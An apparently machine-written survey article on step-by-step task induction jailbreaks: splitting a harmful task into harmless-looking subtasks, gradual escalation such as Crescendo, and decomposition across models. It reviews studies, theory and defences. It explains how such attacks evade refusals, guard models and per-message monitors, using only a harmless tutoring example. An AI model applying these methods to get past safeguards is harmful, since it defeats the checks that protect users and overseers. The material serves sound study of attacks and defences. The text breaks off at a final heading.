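# Step-by-step task induction: jailbreaking language and vision-language models by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps

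## What step-by-step task induction is

Step-by-step task induction is a way of getting an AI model to complete a task it would refuse if asked outright. The user splits the task into subtasks that each look harmless, then takes the model through them until the results add up to the whole. Researchers have studied the strategy since 2023, at first in text-only models and later in models that also take images. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) treats query splitting as an established technique. It summarizes earlier work as showing that models that reject a harmful query are more vulnerable when the same query arrives as a series of steps that are each benign or ambiguous.

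A harmless arithmetic example shows the pattern. Suppose a school instructs its language-model tutor not to solve graded exercises. One exercise asks what 1,200 will grow to in three years at 5% compound interest. When a pupil pastes it in, the tutor refuses to solve it but may offer a hint. The pupil then asks for 1.05 squared, and the tutor gives 1.1025. The pupil asks for that number times 1.05 and gets 1.157625, then asks for that times 1,200 and gets 1,389.15. The tutor has now solved the graded exercise through three multiplications, none of which its instructions forbid.

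Real tutoring systems use rules like this one. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of extended conversations with language models, describes a system that steers a tutor to withhold answers so that pupils try for themselves first. It also describes a benchmark for teaching failures that appear only in long tutoring dialogues.

### The basic terms

A language model bases each reply on its context, which is all the text and images it can take into account at that moment. In a chat, the context holds the operator's instructions, the user's earlier messages, the model's earlier replies and the new message. Li and colleagues write this history at turn *t* as *h*ₜ = (*q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ₜ), where each *q* is an input and each *r* a reply, and treat the next reply as a draw from a distribution that depends on *h*ₜ. The model's earlier replies therefore help shape its next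 one, while text and images outside the context do not affect it. A new conversation normally starts without the old one in its context, unless the service adds some form of memory. Contexts are finite, so the service may have to cut or summarise the beginning of a very long conversation.

Developers use safety training to teach a model to refuse illegal, unethical or dangerous tasks. The refusal rate is the share of tasks it refuses. The simplest test of this training is a whole-task request, which openly asks for the forbidden task in one message.

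Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. It can run before the main model, after it, or both. An ordinary guard model judges one request or answer at a time, while a stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. To do this across conversations, the monitor needs linkable requests, which are requests the service can tell come from the same user.

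A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's refusals. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe it as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. It is less clear whether all task splitting counts as jailbreaking. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, use "jailbreak" only when someone circumvents the refusal mechanism and the model produces malicious output, and they present their own task-splitting method as misuse without jailbreaking. The tutor example shows why they might want the distinction, since every reply followed the tutor's rule but the pupil still came away with what the rule was meant to withhold.

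The same ambiguity affects the field's main statistic. The attack success rate is the share of forbidden tasks that an attack completes, but the criterion for completion varies a good deal between tests. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a common one, which counts how often the attack forces the model to return an explicitly forbidden output. A judge using that criterion would find no worked solution in any single reply by the tutor, while a judge who asked whether the pupil now has the number 1,389.15 would record a success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, declines to compare published success rates for attacks over several turns, because the studies differ in their tasks, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It asks researchers to state whether success means one harmful response or a completed harmful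 task, a choice that can decide the result when each response looks harmless.

Success also means little if the attacker could have managed without the guarded model. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a strong guarded model than with a weak unguarded one alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write it for a set of tasks *T* as

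Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks that the attack completes accurately and *r*_weak the share that the weak model completes when the attacker simply asks it. If the weak model alone solved 10 of 50 tasks and the attack solved 30, the uplift would be 40 percentage points. A pupil with a pocket calculator gets an uplift of about zero from the tutor's multiplications.

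A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A vision-language model accepts both text and images, so an attacker can place part of a request in a picture.

### Three forms, by what the model can see

A single-prompt attack, by contrast, puts the whole forbidden request into one message and disguises or reframes it. Some attackers append a string of characters that a computer search has found to suppress refusals. Others give the model a role to play, or argue that the request is legitimate. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that separates jailbreaks into their components, notes that most of the logic of these attacks is in the prompt itself. According to Russinovich and colleagues, input filters can defend effectively against such prompts once someone has discovered them, since the prompts often contain recognisably malicious content.

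Step-by-step task induction presents a request in parts. A single-prompt attack can also take many messages, so counting messages is not enough to tell the two apart, but each of its messages contains the whole request. In PAIR, a well-known single-prompt method, a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, which can take twenty attempts. Task induction attacks differ in how many parts of the request the model has in its context at once.

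**Staged reasoning** sets out a chain of steps in one prompt, and the model uses its conclusion at each step in the next. In *VisCRA* (2025), an example for vision-language models, a single input has the model first draw a limited inference about one part of an image and then reason onward from it. This is the form closest to a single-prompt attack, and some researchers would not group it with the others. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a review of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), requires at least two queries with their replies, or several coordinated conversations, which excludes staged reasoning. As in the longer attacks, though, the model's own intermediate results carry the task forward. The model can also see every step, so a lack of information cannot explain a failure to refuse.

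**Gradual escalation** spreads the steps over one conversation, which moves from a harmless subject to a forbidden one. Russinovich and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Crescendo. It opens with a general question related to the target and builds each new message on the model's last reply, so the user rarely has to name the target and the model's own text supplies most of the sensitive content. They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Here too the model has the whole path in its context, and the attack depends on that. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of methods for testing models by attacking them, points out that models that keep little or no conversation history are inherently more resistant to Crescendo. The attacker also has more to decide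 than with a single prompt. The decisions listed in *MT-JailBench* include how to use the model's earlier answers, when to retry, when to change direction and when to stop.

A **decomposition attack** sends the subtasks as separate requests, each in its own context, and the attacker combines the answers. In the version that Brown and colleagues analyse, the attacker has a strong model with safeguards and a weak model without them. The strong model answers the benign-looking subtasks, and the weak one assembles the final result, so the forbidden task never appears in any of the strong model's contexts. When models act through tools, the attacker may combine the effects of their actions instead of text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes settings in which an outside program splits the task and spreads the requests over time and across different tools and agents,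 so that none of them receives the whole plan.

The tutoring assistant could meet each of these in a harmless version.

| Kind of request | What the pupil does | What the tutor has in context at the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-task request | Pastes the exercise and asks for the answer | The exercise |
| Single-prompt attack | Pastes the exercise and claims to be the teacher writing an answer key | The exercise, under a false description |
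| Staged reasoning | Lists all three multiplications in one message, each starting from the last result | Every step and the tutor's own intermediate results |
| Gradual escalation | Asks what compound interest is, then for a worked example, then for examples ever closer to the exercise | The whole conversation, including the tutor's own examples |
| Decomposition attack | Gets three classmates to ask for one multiplication each | One multiplication |

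Real attacks do not always fit one row. *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) recasts a harmful goal as a series of legitimate-looking reasoning problems and poses them over several turns, so it is both staged reasoning and a conversation. The pupil's original three questions are also a mixed case, because they split the task as a decomposition attack does but keep all the parts in one chat. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues group that kind of splitting with the escalating dialogues and keep a separate class for attacks that divide the task among isolated sessions. They allow a method to have several labels, but their two reviewers still initially agreed on only 40 of 45 methods. For a defender, the useful distinction is probably whether the parts share a context, because a defence that reads the conversation has access to all the parts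 in the mixed case but only one in the isolated case.

All this assumes that the subtasks look harmless, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests directly. It presents a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and uses a language model to split each task into subtasks. The researchers then showed every subtask to three guard models that had played no part in building the benchmark, without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks. The guard models labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the subtasks benign on average. This shows that the subtasks' harmless appearance is not just the attacker's claim, though the result covers only three classifiers, and a guarded model may still refuse a subtask that a classifier lets through.

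### What the tutor can notice

In *SoK*, Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes that a defence can observe: a single turn, a whole session, and several sessions that the service can link. The pupil's three questions look quite different at each scope.

A tutor that checks each question alone would see "What is 1.05 squared?" and the multiplication after it as ordinary requests. The last question gives slightly more away, since it contains the 1,200 from the exercise and 1.157625, which is 1.05 cubed. A tutor with the exercise sheet might recognise the combination, but without the sheet it would see only a multiplication. Most guard models also judge messages without such context. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* uses the term "direct harm" for a harmful aim that a single message achieves by itself, and notes that guard models for single prompts come from that setting, in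 which the monitor needs no context. The pasted exercise would be the tutor's equivalent of direct harm, but none of the three multiplications would be.

A tutor that remembers the conversation can combine the questions into 1,200 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 and match the product to the exercise, but it may be able to do so only after it has given most of the help. The first two questions fit any three-year calculation at 5%, including ordinary practice, and the 1,200 appears only in the third. If the tutor declines at that point, it has judged the situation correctly but prevents little, because the pupil already has 1.157625 and can do the last multiplication on paper. If it declined earlier, it would also turn away pupils who are practising for honest reasons.

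If three different pupils each ask one of the three questions, each conversation contains only one multiplication, and remembering all of it doesn't help the tutor recognise the exercise. To see the exercise, the school would have to compare the conversations and have some reason to connect them. One faint clue is that the 1.1025 the tutor gave to one pupil appears in another pupil's question. But in a class where thirty pupils are studying compound interest, the same numbers would appear in many unrelated conversations. If the pupils use the tutor without logging in, the school cannot even tell whether they are three people or one.

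### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than language models. Isaac Asimov used it in his fiction as a loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several robots together poison a man, though each performs an action that seems innocent to it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) mentions this precedent in a footnote and gives what seems to be the earliest full description of the strategy for language models, under the name "mosaic prompts". A user requests permissible pieces in separate contexts and combines them into something the provider would not have permitted. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it acknowledges that the user has to know how the pieces fit together. For example, a user could assemble any forbidden text from a model that outputs single letters, but only if they could already write that text themselves.

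Three studies in 2024 turned the idea into working attacks. In April, Russinovich and colleagues, then at Microsoft, published Crescendo, an attack that works inside a single ordinary conversation. They first ran it by hand against public chat systems including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, then built a tool to automate it. They found that, once a conversation had reached its target, some systems would produce images they refused when asked directly. They also complained that all the benchmarks of the time tested only single-turn jailbreaks.

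In June, Jones and colleagues addressed the limitation in the mosaic argument by adding a second model. They reasoned that many malicious tasks combine hard but benign parts with easy but malicious ones. The attacker gives the hard parts to a strong guarded model and the easy parts to a weak model that rarely refuses. They tested one version in which a person split the task, and another in which the weak model proposed related benign tasks itself and used the strong model's solutions as examples. The second version is the greater threat because the attacker no longer has to know how to split the task.

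Glukhov and colleagues followed in July with an attack that automates the whole cycle for questions. One model writes a batch of subquestions and sends them to a target model, while a guard model screens the target's inputs and outputs. The attacking model then extracts what is useful from the replies, can write further subquestions based on them, and finally answers the original question. They measured success by how much the attacker's confidence in the correct answer rose, not by whether the target model said anything forbidden.

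By August 2026, Li and colleagues had collected 45 methods for jailbreaking models over several turns or sessions. In their controlled experiments, they tested only attacks within a single conversation, because they found no implementation of a multi-session attack that suited such tests.

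## Three explanations of why it works

Researchers explain the success of step-by-step task induction in three main ways, and each implies a different remedy. The training-gap explanation is that the model learned to refuse from single requests, so it handles sequences of requests poorly. The harmless-parts explanation is that each step really is harmless, so nobody can judge the steps correctly one at a time. The ordinary-jailbreak explanation is that the strategy is less special than it looks, because long attacks get more attempts and much of their content would also work in one message. All three could be partly right, since they may apply to different forms of the strategy, and some papers give evidence for more than one.

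### The training gap

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by showing it a harmful request with a good reply and a bad one, then adjusting the model until the good reply becomes more likely than the bad. In use, the model answers after a series of messages that may look like nothing in the training data. On this view, training makes refusal depend on the latest message and very little on where the conversation is leading.

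Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *SaFeR-Steer* that single exchanges and fixed dialogue templates still dominate safety training for vision-language models. Two of the datasets they compare, with about 30,000 and 100,000 examples, contain no conversation longer than one exchange. *TurnWise* (2026) describes a similar shortage of longer conversations in the general training of open models, and reports that synthetic conversations significantly improved the models' performance over several turns. Both papers deal with open models and public data, so they don't show how much conversational data the large companies use.

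Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the explanation a mathematical form. They define the risk of a conversation of *T* turns as the expected number of unsafe replies in it:

*R* = Σₜ P(reply *t* is unsafe, given the history up to that point).

They prove that a model's training loss on single prompts cannot, without further assumptions, put a useful upper limit on *R*. Two models can have the same loss while one gives no unsafe replies and the other gives one at every turn, because the loss doesn't measure behavior on histories outside the data. The proof applies to any finite set of training examples, including conversations. A useful limit depends on how well the examples cover the situations that an attack creates.

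Their second result states when training on single requests does carry over:

*R*(retrained model) ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2*s* − Δ))] · *B* + *L*.

Here *B* is the risk that the original model would show in the situations an attack on the retrained model reaches. ρ is the share of *B* in situations that match a training example with the same harmful aim, and Δ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe continuations in those examples. The slack *s* allows for differences between a direct request and a conversation with the same aim, and *L* is any risk that training added elsewhere. If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 2 and *L* is zero, the limit is about 0.49*B* when *s* is 0.5, but it rises to *B* when *s* is 1, and the theorem then guarantees no improvement. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether the model responds to a conversation much as it would to the direct request. It is also weaker than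 it may look, because an attack on the original model might have reached different situations.

The clearest evidence of poor transfer comes from circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, cite earlier tests in which the defence cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. They then ran automated Crescendo attacks on the same defended model, and 54.2% succeeded, compared with 64.2% on the undefended version. Some of the contrast between single-turn and multi-turn results may arise because the test allowed up to ten turns and ten backtracks per attack. The automatic scorer's judgements of success also sometimes differed from the researchers'. The pattern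 extends beyond this one small model. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that several frontier models that looked robust on isolated queries failed rapidly and reproducibly in structured conversations.

Better training helps, as we would expect if training is the problem. Hu and colleagues trained a vision-language model against a second model that adapted its attacks to the first model's replies. Their reward combined a conversation's average score with the score of its worst turn, so that a good average would not hide one unsafe reply. The 7-billion-parameter version's safety score on conversations rose from 24.66 to 64.89, and its helpfulness also rose.

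In *TRACE*, Li and colleagues still trained on single requests but changed which words in each reply the training emphasised. Across five open models and seven multi-turn attacks, the mean attack success rate was 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for previous methods. This is encouraging for training as a defence, but it counts slightly against the simplest version of the explanation, because single requests should not have helped this much if a lack of conversations in the data were the whole problem. What the model learns from each example apparently matters too.

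The explanation predicts that a well-trained model with the whole conversation in its context will refuse a harmful sequence of subtasks about as reliably as a request for the whole task. It explains much less when the subtasks arrive in separate contexts, because training cannot make a model respond to messages it never receives, and teaching it to refuse each subtask would make sense only if the subtasks were recognisably harmful.

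### Harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues start from the possibility that they are not. A model could then help someone reach a forbidden answer without producing it, as the tutor did. To make this precise, they distinguish two kinds of attacker.

A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a particular kind of output. For each request there is a set of forbidden answers, and the attacker scores 1 if the model's answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't. An *inferential adversary* wants to know something, and any answer that helps will do. The natural measure of success is therefore a change in the attacker's beliefs. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before talking to the model, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

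*p*′ · log(*p*′ / *p*).

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone would be the same for both. Multiplying by *p*′ gives more weight to the rise that ends at a higher probability, and with natural logarithms the two cases come to about 0.02 and 1.98. If the pupil's exercise were a multiple-choice question with four options and the pupil had no idea of the answer, *p* would be 0.25. After the three multiplications *p*′ would be 1, so the leakage would be log 4, or about 1.39.

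In the general definition, Glukhov and colleagues add up the leakage over all forbidden answers and average it over the model's possible replies. They leave out any confidence the attacker gains in permitted answers, because a provider has no reason to mind if an attacker becomes certain of something harmless or false.

They then ask what a defence would have to guarantee. Their standard, which they call *information censorship*, sets a limit ε on expected leakage over *k* questions. The limit has to hold for the worst choice of questions and for every set of starting beliefs that the provider considers possible. Checking each answer for forbidden text gives no such guarantee. The attacker can also open a new context for every question, so the defence cannot rely on remembering the earlier ones. Under that restriction, they prove that if one answer can leak at most ε, then *k* answers can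 leak at most

*k*ε + a term for the dependence between the answers.

Even where the extra term is zero, the leakage allowed per answer shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. To use this bound to keep total leakage below 0.5 over 100 questions, a provider would have to limit each answer to 0.005.

One simple defence in the paper meets the standard. The service gives the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. To meet the limit, *t* can be at most ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single question. If that maximum were 1, the service in the example would answer one question in 200. The defence treats honest users the same way, so their expected benefit would also fall to one two-hundredth wherever the service applied it.

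A cleverer defence could be less wasteful, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that meets the standard must limit what an honest user can learn. The limit is ε plus terms that grow as the user's question diverges from the attacker's. Someone asking about an unrelated subject may lose very little, while people with legitimate questions close to the forbidden ones, such as pupils who really are practising compound interest, lose the most.

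These theorems concern worst-case guarantees, a demanding standard. A provider that aimed only to stop most attackers, or that could link requests and identify who was asking, might lose far less usefulness than the one-in-200 example suggests. It is also hard to see how anyone would calculate the largest leakage over all possible questions, so the definitions are more useful for describing the problem than for designing a filter. Glukhov and colleagues compare the situation to data privacy. Publishers of datasets once thought removing people's names was enough, until researchers identified individuals from combinations of the remaining details. That failure led to differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a release can reveal about any one person.

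The strongest experimental support comes from Jones and colleagues, who tested whether a weak unguarded model could turn a strong model's permitted answers into something harmful. One task, with 300 test cases, was to write working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. The strong model, Claude 3 Opus, never succeeded alone because it almost always refused. The weak model, Llama 2 70B, succeeded in 2.0% of cases when asked directly, while the two models together succeeded in 42.7%.

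The experiment also included a control in which the weak model did both parts of the split task itself. It succeeded 3.3% of the time, so splitting the task achieved almost nothing without the strong model. The gain from adding the strong model varied a lot between weak models. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Opus, while Llama 2 13B's rose from zero to only 4.0%. In a second task, where the weak model did the splitting, Mixtral 8x7B's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus.

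Jones and colleagues used one language model to write the test cases and another to judge the results. They acknowledge that they did not try very hard to jailbreak the strong models, and a good jailbreak might have beaten the combination of models on some tasks. This doesn't much affect their main argument that the risk remains even if nobody can jailbreak the strong model. In their experiments, the attacker used the strong model as its developer intended, and every answer it gave was one an honest programmer might want.

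It is unclear how many subtasks are harmless in this full sense. Brown and colleagues call it impossible to detect misuse from individual prompts, yet in their own tests GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the subtasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. The program that split the tasks may have left signs of their purpose in the questions. Or the models may have refused innocent questions about sensitive subjects, which would be an example of the drawback that Glukhov and colleagues describe. The guard models in *Hidden in Plain Sight* labelled nearly all the subtasks as benign, but the benchmark's own splitting program had disguised some of the steps, so the label could also mean that the classifier had missed something. This matters for defence because a better classifier might learn to recognise disguised steps, but it could not detect harm in steps that are actually harmless.

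The harmless-parts explanation also doesn't cover every form of task induction. Glukhov and colleagues set gradual escalation apart because a method like Crescendo still ends with the model producing forbidden text, which an output filter could stop. The explanation fits decomposition attacks best, where the final assembly happens elsewhere.

For those attacks, it predicts that extra information will help a defence more than extra intelligence. A monitor that sees all the subtasks together can judge them as a whole, though some honest users will send similar sets of questions. If the service cannot link the requests, it loses that advantage, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) offers a proof of how little the service can then infer.

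### An ordinary jailbreak with more tries

The first two explanations assume that splitting a task has a special effect, but a sceptical alternative is that it simply gives the attacker more chances. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe reply at each turn, however the attacker arranges the conversation. Over ten turns, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *TRACE* includes a general version of this calculation in its proof, but uses it to support the training gap. An attacker who can also rephrase a failed message, go back a step or start again gets many more chances.

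*MT-JailBench* tested five multi-turn attacks under their original settings, with up to 50 interactions, and then limited them all to ten interactions with few retries. Against GPT-5, the success rate of X-Teaming fell from 56.6% to 31.8% and that of ActorBreaker from 35.2% to 15.1%, while Crescendo's barely changed, going from 24.1% to 24.8%. Extra attempts therefore account for much of some methods' success, but apparently none of Crescendo's.

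The other sceptical argument is that the content of a multi-turn attack often works when sent as a single message. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote multi-turn attacks by human testers as single messages, which did as well as the originals or better, by up to 17.5 percentage points. Their headline comparison slightly favours the single messages, because they made three versions of each and counted the best one.

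Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly pasted each of five successful Crescendo conversations, including the model's replies, into a single user message, and the attack generally still worked. This counts somewhat against the foot-in-the-door comparison, because it made almost no difference that the earlier replies arrived as part of the user's text. But the attacker may still need the conversation to obtain those replies. A defender of the training-gap explanation could also argue that a dialogue pasted into one message is as unlike an ordinary training request as a real dialogue is.

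Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of the conversation a known attack needs. They dropped the earliest messages from an attack, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation and let the model write fresh replies. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that still gets about the same score. On average, it was roughly half the original length, and for 111 successful five-message attacks it averaged 51%. In more than half of the successful two-message attacks, the last message was enough by itself.

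This only partly supports the sceptics. As Wei and colleagues note, the attacker may have needed the dropped messages to discover the later ones. And half of a five-message attack is still two or three messages, so the longer attacks usually still needed more than one message after they were shortened.

An average can also make the advantage of conversations look more general than it is. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that authorise payments, comparing single messages with conversations across seven families of attack. At the three middle difficulty levels, 130 attacks succeeded through conversation and 10 through single messages, out of more than 36,000 attempts of each kind. One family accounted for 112 of the 130, and the others showed little difference between conversations and single messages. *APort Vault* warns against applying this result to multi-turn attacks in general, since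 it covers one domain and counts payments made, not refusals. Still, the result is a reason to check each technique separately before concluding that conversation itself weakens a model.

The strongest evidence against the ordinary-jailbreak explanation comes from experiments that keep the number of messages similar and change only how they are organised. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues compared a direct request, repeated rewordings of that request, and a conversation that built up gradually. On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, the rewordings 18%, and the gradual conversation 71%. In a separate test on Llama-3, a deliberately ordered set of questions succeeded 82% of the time and a shuffled set 48%, but on Mistral both always succeeded.

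The 71% may be too high. *MT-JailBench* also tested the method behind it, Foot-in-the-Door, and found that its success rate against GPT-4o dropped from 86.8% to 17.6% when three separate judges had to agree. A lenient judge would probably have inflated the results for the other two conditions too, so their order may well hold under a stricter judge, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per attack and found that conversations beat single adversarial prompts with the same harmful aims, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, its conversations had already produced a successful jailbreak, which gave them an advantage. Brown and colleagues allowed every attack twelve calls, and decomposition still beat all the jailbreaks they tried on GPT-5, though not on every model.

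This evidence suggests that extra attempts exaggerate the advantage of many published attacks but don't account for all of it, so the ordinary-jailbreak explanation looks right only in a weaker form. If extra attempts explained everything, a company could deal with task induction by limiting retries and improving its defences against single prompts. As it is, those measures would still stop some attacks, but a limit on retries would do little against a method like Crescendo.

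### Where the predictions differ

Many of the results above fit more than one explanation because the attacks differ in several ways at once. Four changes to the test conditions should separate the explanations better: giving the model the full history, giving every attack the same number of attempts, letting the model reason for longer before it answers, or adding a monitor that sees all requests and replies. Some of the predictions below do not come directly from the papers. In particular, the row on reasoning extends each explanation to a case its supporters mostly do not discuss.

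| Condition | Training gap | Harmless parts | Ordinary jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees the full history | Current models still fail, but models with better training on sequences refuse | Refusals rise because the model can combine the parts, but it also turns away more honest users | Little changes, since the same content works in one message or several |
| All attacks get equal attempts | Conversations keep a clear advantage over single prompts | Separate subtasks keep their advantage, especially against models that reliably refuse the whole task | Most of the advantage disappears |
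| The model reasons more | It refuses more often if training has taught it to consider where the conversation is going | Reasoning helps when all the parts are in context, but not with one isolated subtask | Reasoning helps about as much as it does against single-prompt attacks |
| A monitor sees everything | It works if its own training included sequences, and otherwise fails as the model does | It catches far more than a check on single requests, at the price of some false alarms | It adds little to a good check on each message and a limit on retries |

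## Whether splitting a task beats asking for it outright

The first comparisons between multi-message and single-message attacks changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of splitting. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (2024) reported that human testers attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had let through fewer than 10% of attacks in earlier tests. Those earlier attacks were automated and used a single message, so the difference could reflect the human attackers, the extra turns or both. Later studies hold more conditions constant, such as the number of attempts, the difficulty of the tasks or what the model has in its context.

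### Hard questions and equal budgets

Brown and colleagues first looked for questions on which splitting could give an attacker uplift. Such questions must be too hard for a weak unguarded model, and the strong model must refuse them when asked directly. Existing test sets mostly failed one of these conditions. Two Claude Sonnet models answered more than 99.9% of WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, without refusing. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak.

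They make a similar complaint about earlier work on decomposition. Glukhov and colleagues had measured leakage on WMDP, and the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published do not draw refusals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. (Jones and colleagues had tested an older model, Claude 3 Opus, which did refuse.)

The new set started as 4,800 questions that GPT-4.1 adapted from WMDP to make them more harmful. Brown and colleagues kept a question only if several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer, a Claude Sonnet model refused it, and two weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% survived, and the comparison of attacks used the 50 biology questions among them. The "correct" answer is the one the strong models agreed on, so it could be wrong if they shared a mistake. But ten models' scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their general ability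 on biology tests, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's own biology questions.

Each attack then had twelve calls to the guarded model per question. Three attacks used a single prompt, Crescendo escalated gradually, and two versions of decomposition were tested, the later one using a better-trained model to write the subtasks. The table gives the percentage of questions each attack got right. The single-prompt column shows the best of the three results for each model, which slightly favours that kind of attack.

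| Guarded model | Direct request | Best single-prompt attack | Gradual escalation | Decomposition, first version | Decomposition, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 20.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
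| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Splitting had by far its largest advantage on GPT-5. A direct request got the right answer 1.3% of the time, mainly because GPT-5 refused. The best single-prompt attack reached 18.7%, gradual escalation 13.0%, and the improved decomposition attack 50.6%. The first version of the decomposition attack reached 45.3%, so the lead doesn't depend on the better training.

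To get the uplift, we subtract the weak model's own score from the 50.6 points. Brown and colleagues report that this score was close to random guessing, which would be about 25% if the questions kept WMDP's four options. That gives decomposition an uplift of roughly 26 points on GPT-5. On the same baseline, the single-prompt and gradual attacks on GPT-5 had negative uplift because they scored below guessing.

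The scoring slightly favors decomposition. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, but in a decomposition attack the weak model can still guess at the end. Someone using a jailbreak could also guess after each refusal. If every failure of the best single-prompt attack on GPT-5 was a refusal, guessing would raise its score from 18.7% to about 39%, and decomposition's lead would shrink from 32 points to about 12. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the best single-prompt attack was already about level with decomposition, guessing after refusals could put the single-prompt attack well ahead.

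On several models, single-prompt attacks did as well as decomposition or better without any such allowance. Part of the reason is that the filter selected questions that Claude Sonnet models refused, which did not guarantee that other models would refuse them. o3-mini answered 77.7% of the questions correctly on a direct request, so a single-prompt attack on a model like that has only a few refusals left to overcome. When the attack succeeds, the strong model answers the whole question directly, whereas decomposition leaves the weak model to work out the final answer from fragments.

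How often a model refuses direct requests doesn't fully explain how much splitting helps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted direct requests almost as well as GPT-5 did, yet the best single-prompt attack against it matched decomposition. GPT-5 differed in that it also resisted disguised versions of the whole request. How much an attacker gains by splitting therefore depends on how well the other attacks work. With 50 questions, each one is worth two percentage points, so a question or two could easily account for the small differences in the table. The gap on GPT-5 amounts to about 16 questions.

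Brown and colleagues found that splitting did worse than asking directly on ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer anyway. On refused questions, accuracy improved as the number of subtasks grew. They conclude that splitting is not a better way to solve problems in general, because if it were, it would have helped on the permitted questions too. It is useful for getting answers from a model that would otherwise refuse.

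A small calculation shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose that a strong model is right 90% of the time when it answers, and that splitting produces the right answer only 50% of the time because the weak model asks some unhelpful subquestions and draws some wrong conclusions. If the model refuses a share *r* of direct requests, asking directly succeeds at a rate of

0.9 × (1 − *r*).

Splitting is better only if asking directly succeeds less than half the time, which happens when the refusal rate *r* is above about 44%. At a refusal rate of 95%, asking directly succeeds 4.5% of the time, and splitting is far better. At 10%, asking directly succeeds 81% of the time and is the better choice. A single-prompt attack works by lowering *r*, so the more often one works on a model, the less an attacker gains from splitting.

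These results fit the harmless-parts explanation, which predicted that separate subtasks would keep their advantage under equal budgets, mostly against models that reliably refuse the whole task. They fit the training-gap explanation less well, because it predicted an advantage for conversations, and Crescendo did worse than the best single-prompt attack on six of the seven models. But a limit of twelve calls may favor single-prompt attacks, which can make a new attempt with each call, while a conversation may use most of the twelve to reach its target once.

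The result also depends on what the gradual conversation is compared with. In the *SoK* experiment on GPT-4o, a gradual conversation easily beat repeated rewordings of the direct request. The single-prompt attacks in the table were purpose-built, and the best of them slightly outscored Crescendo on the same model, 70.7% to 65.3%. The two studies used different tasks and judges, but their results suggest that a gradual conversation works much better than a naive single request and has little or no advantage over a well-designed one.

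### Agents that carry out the steps

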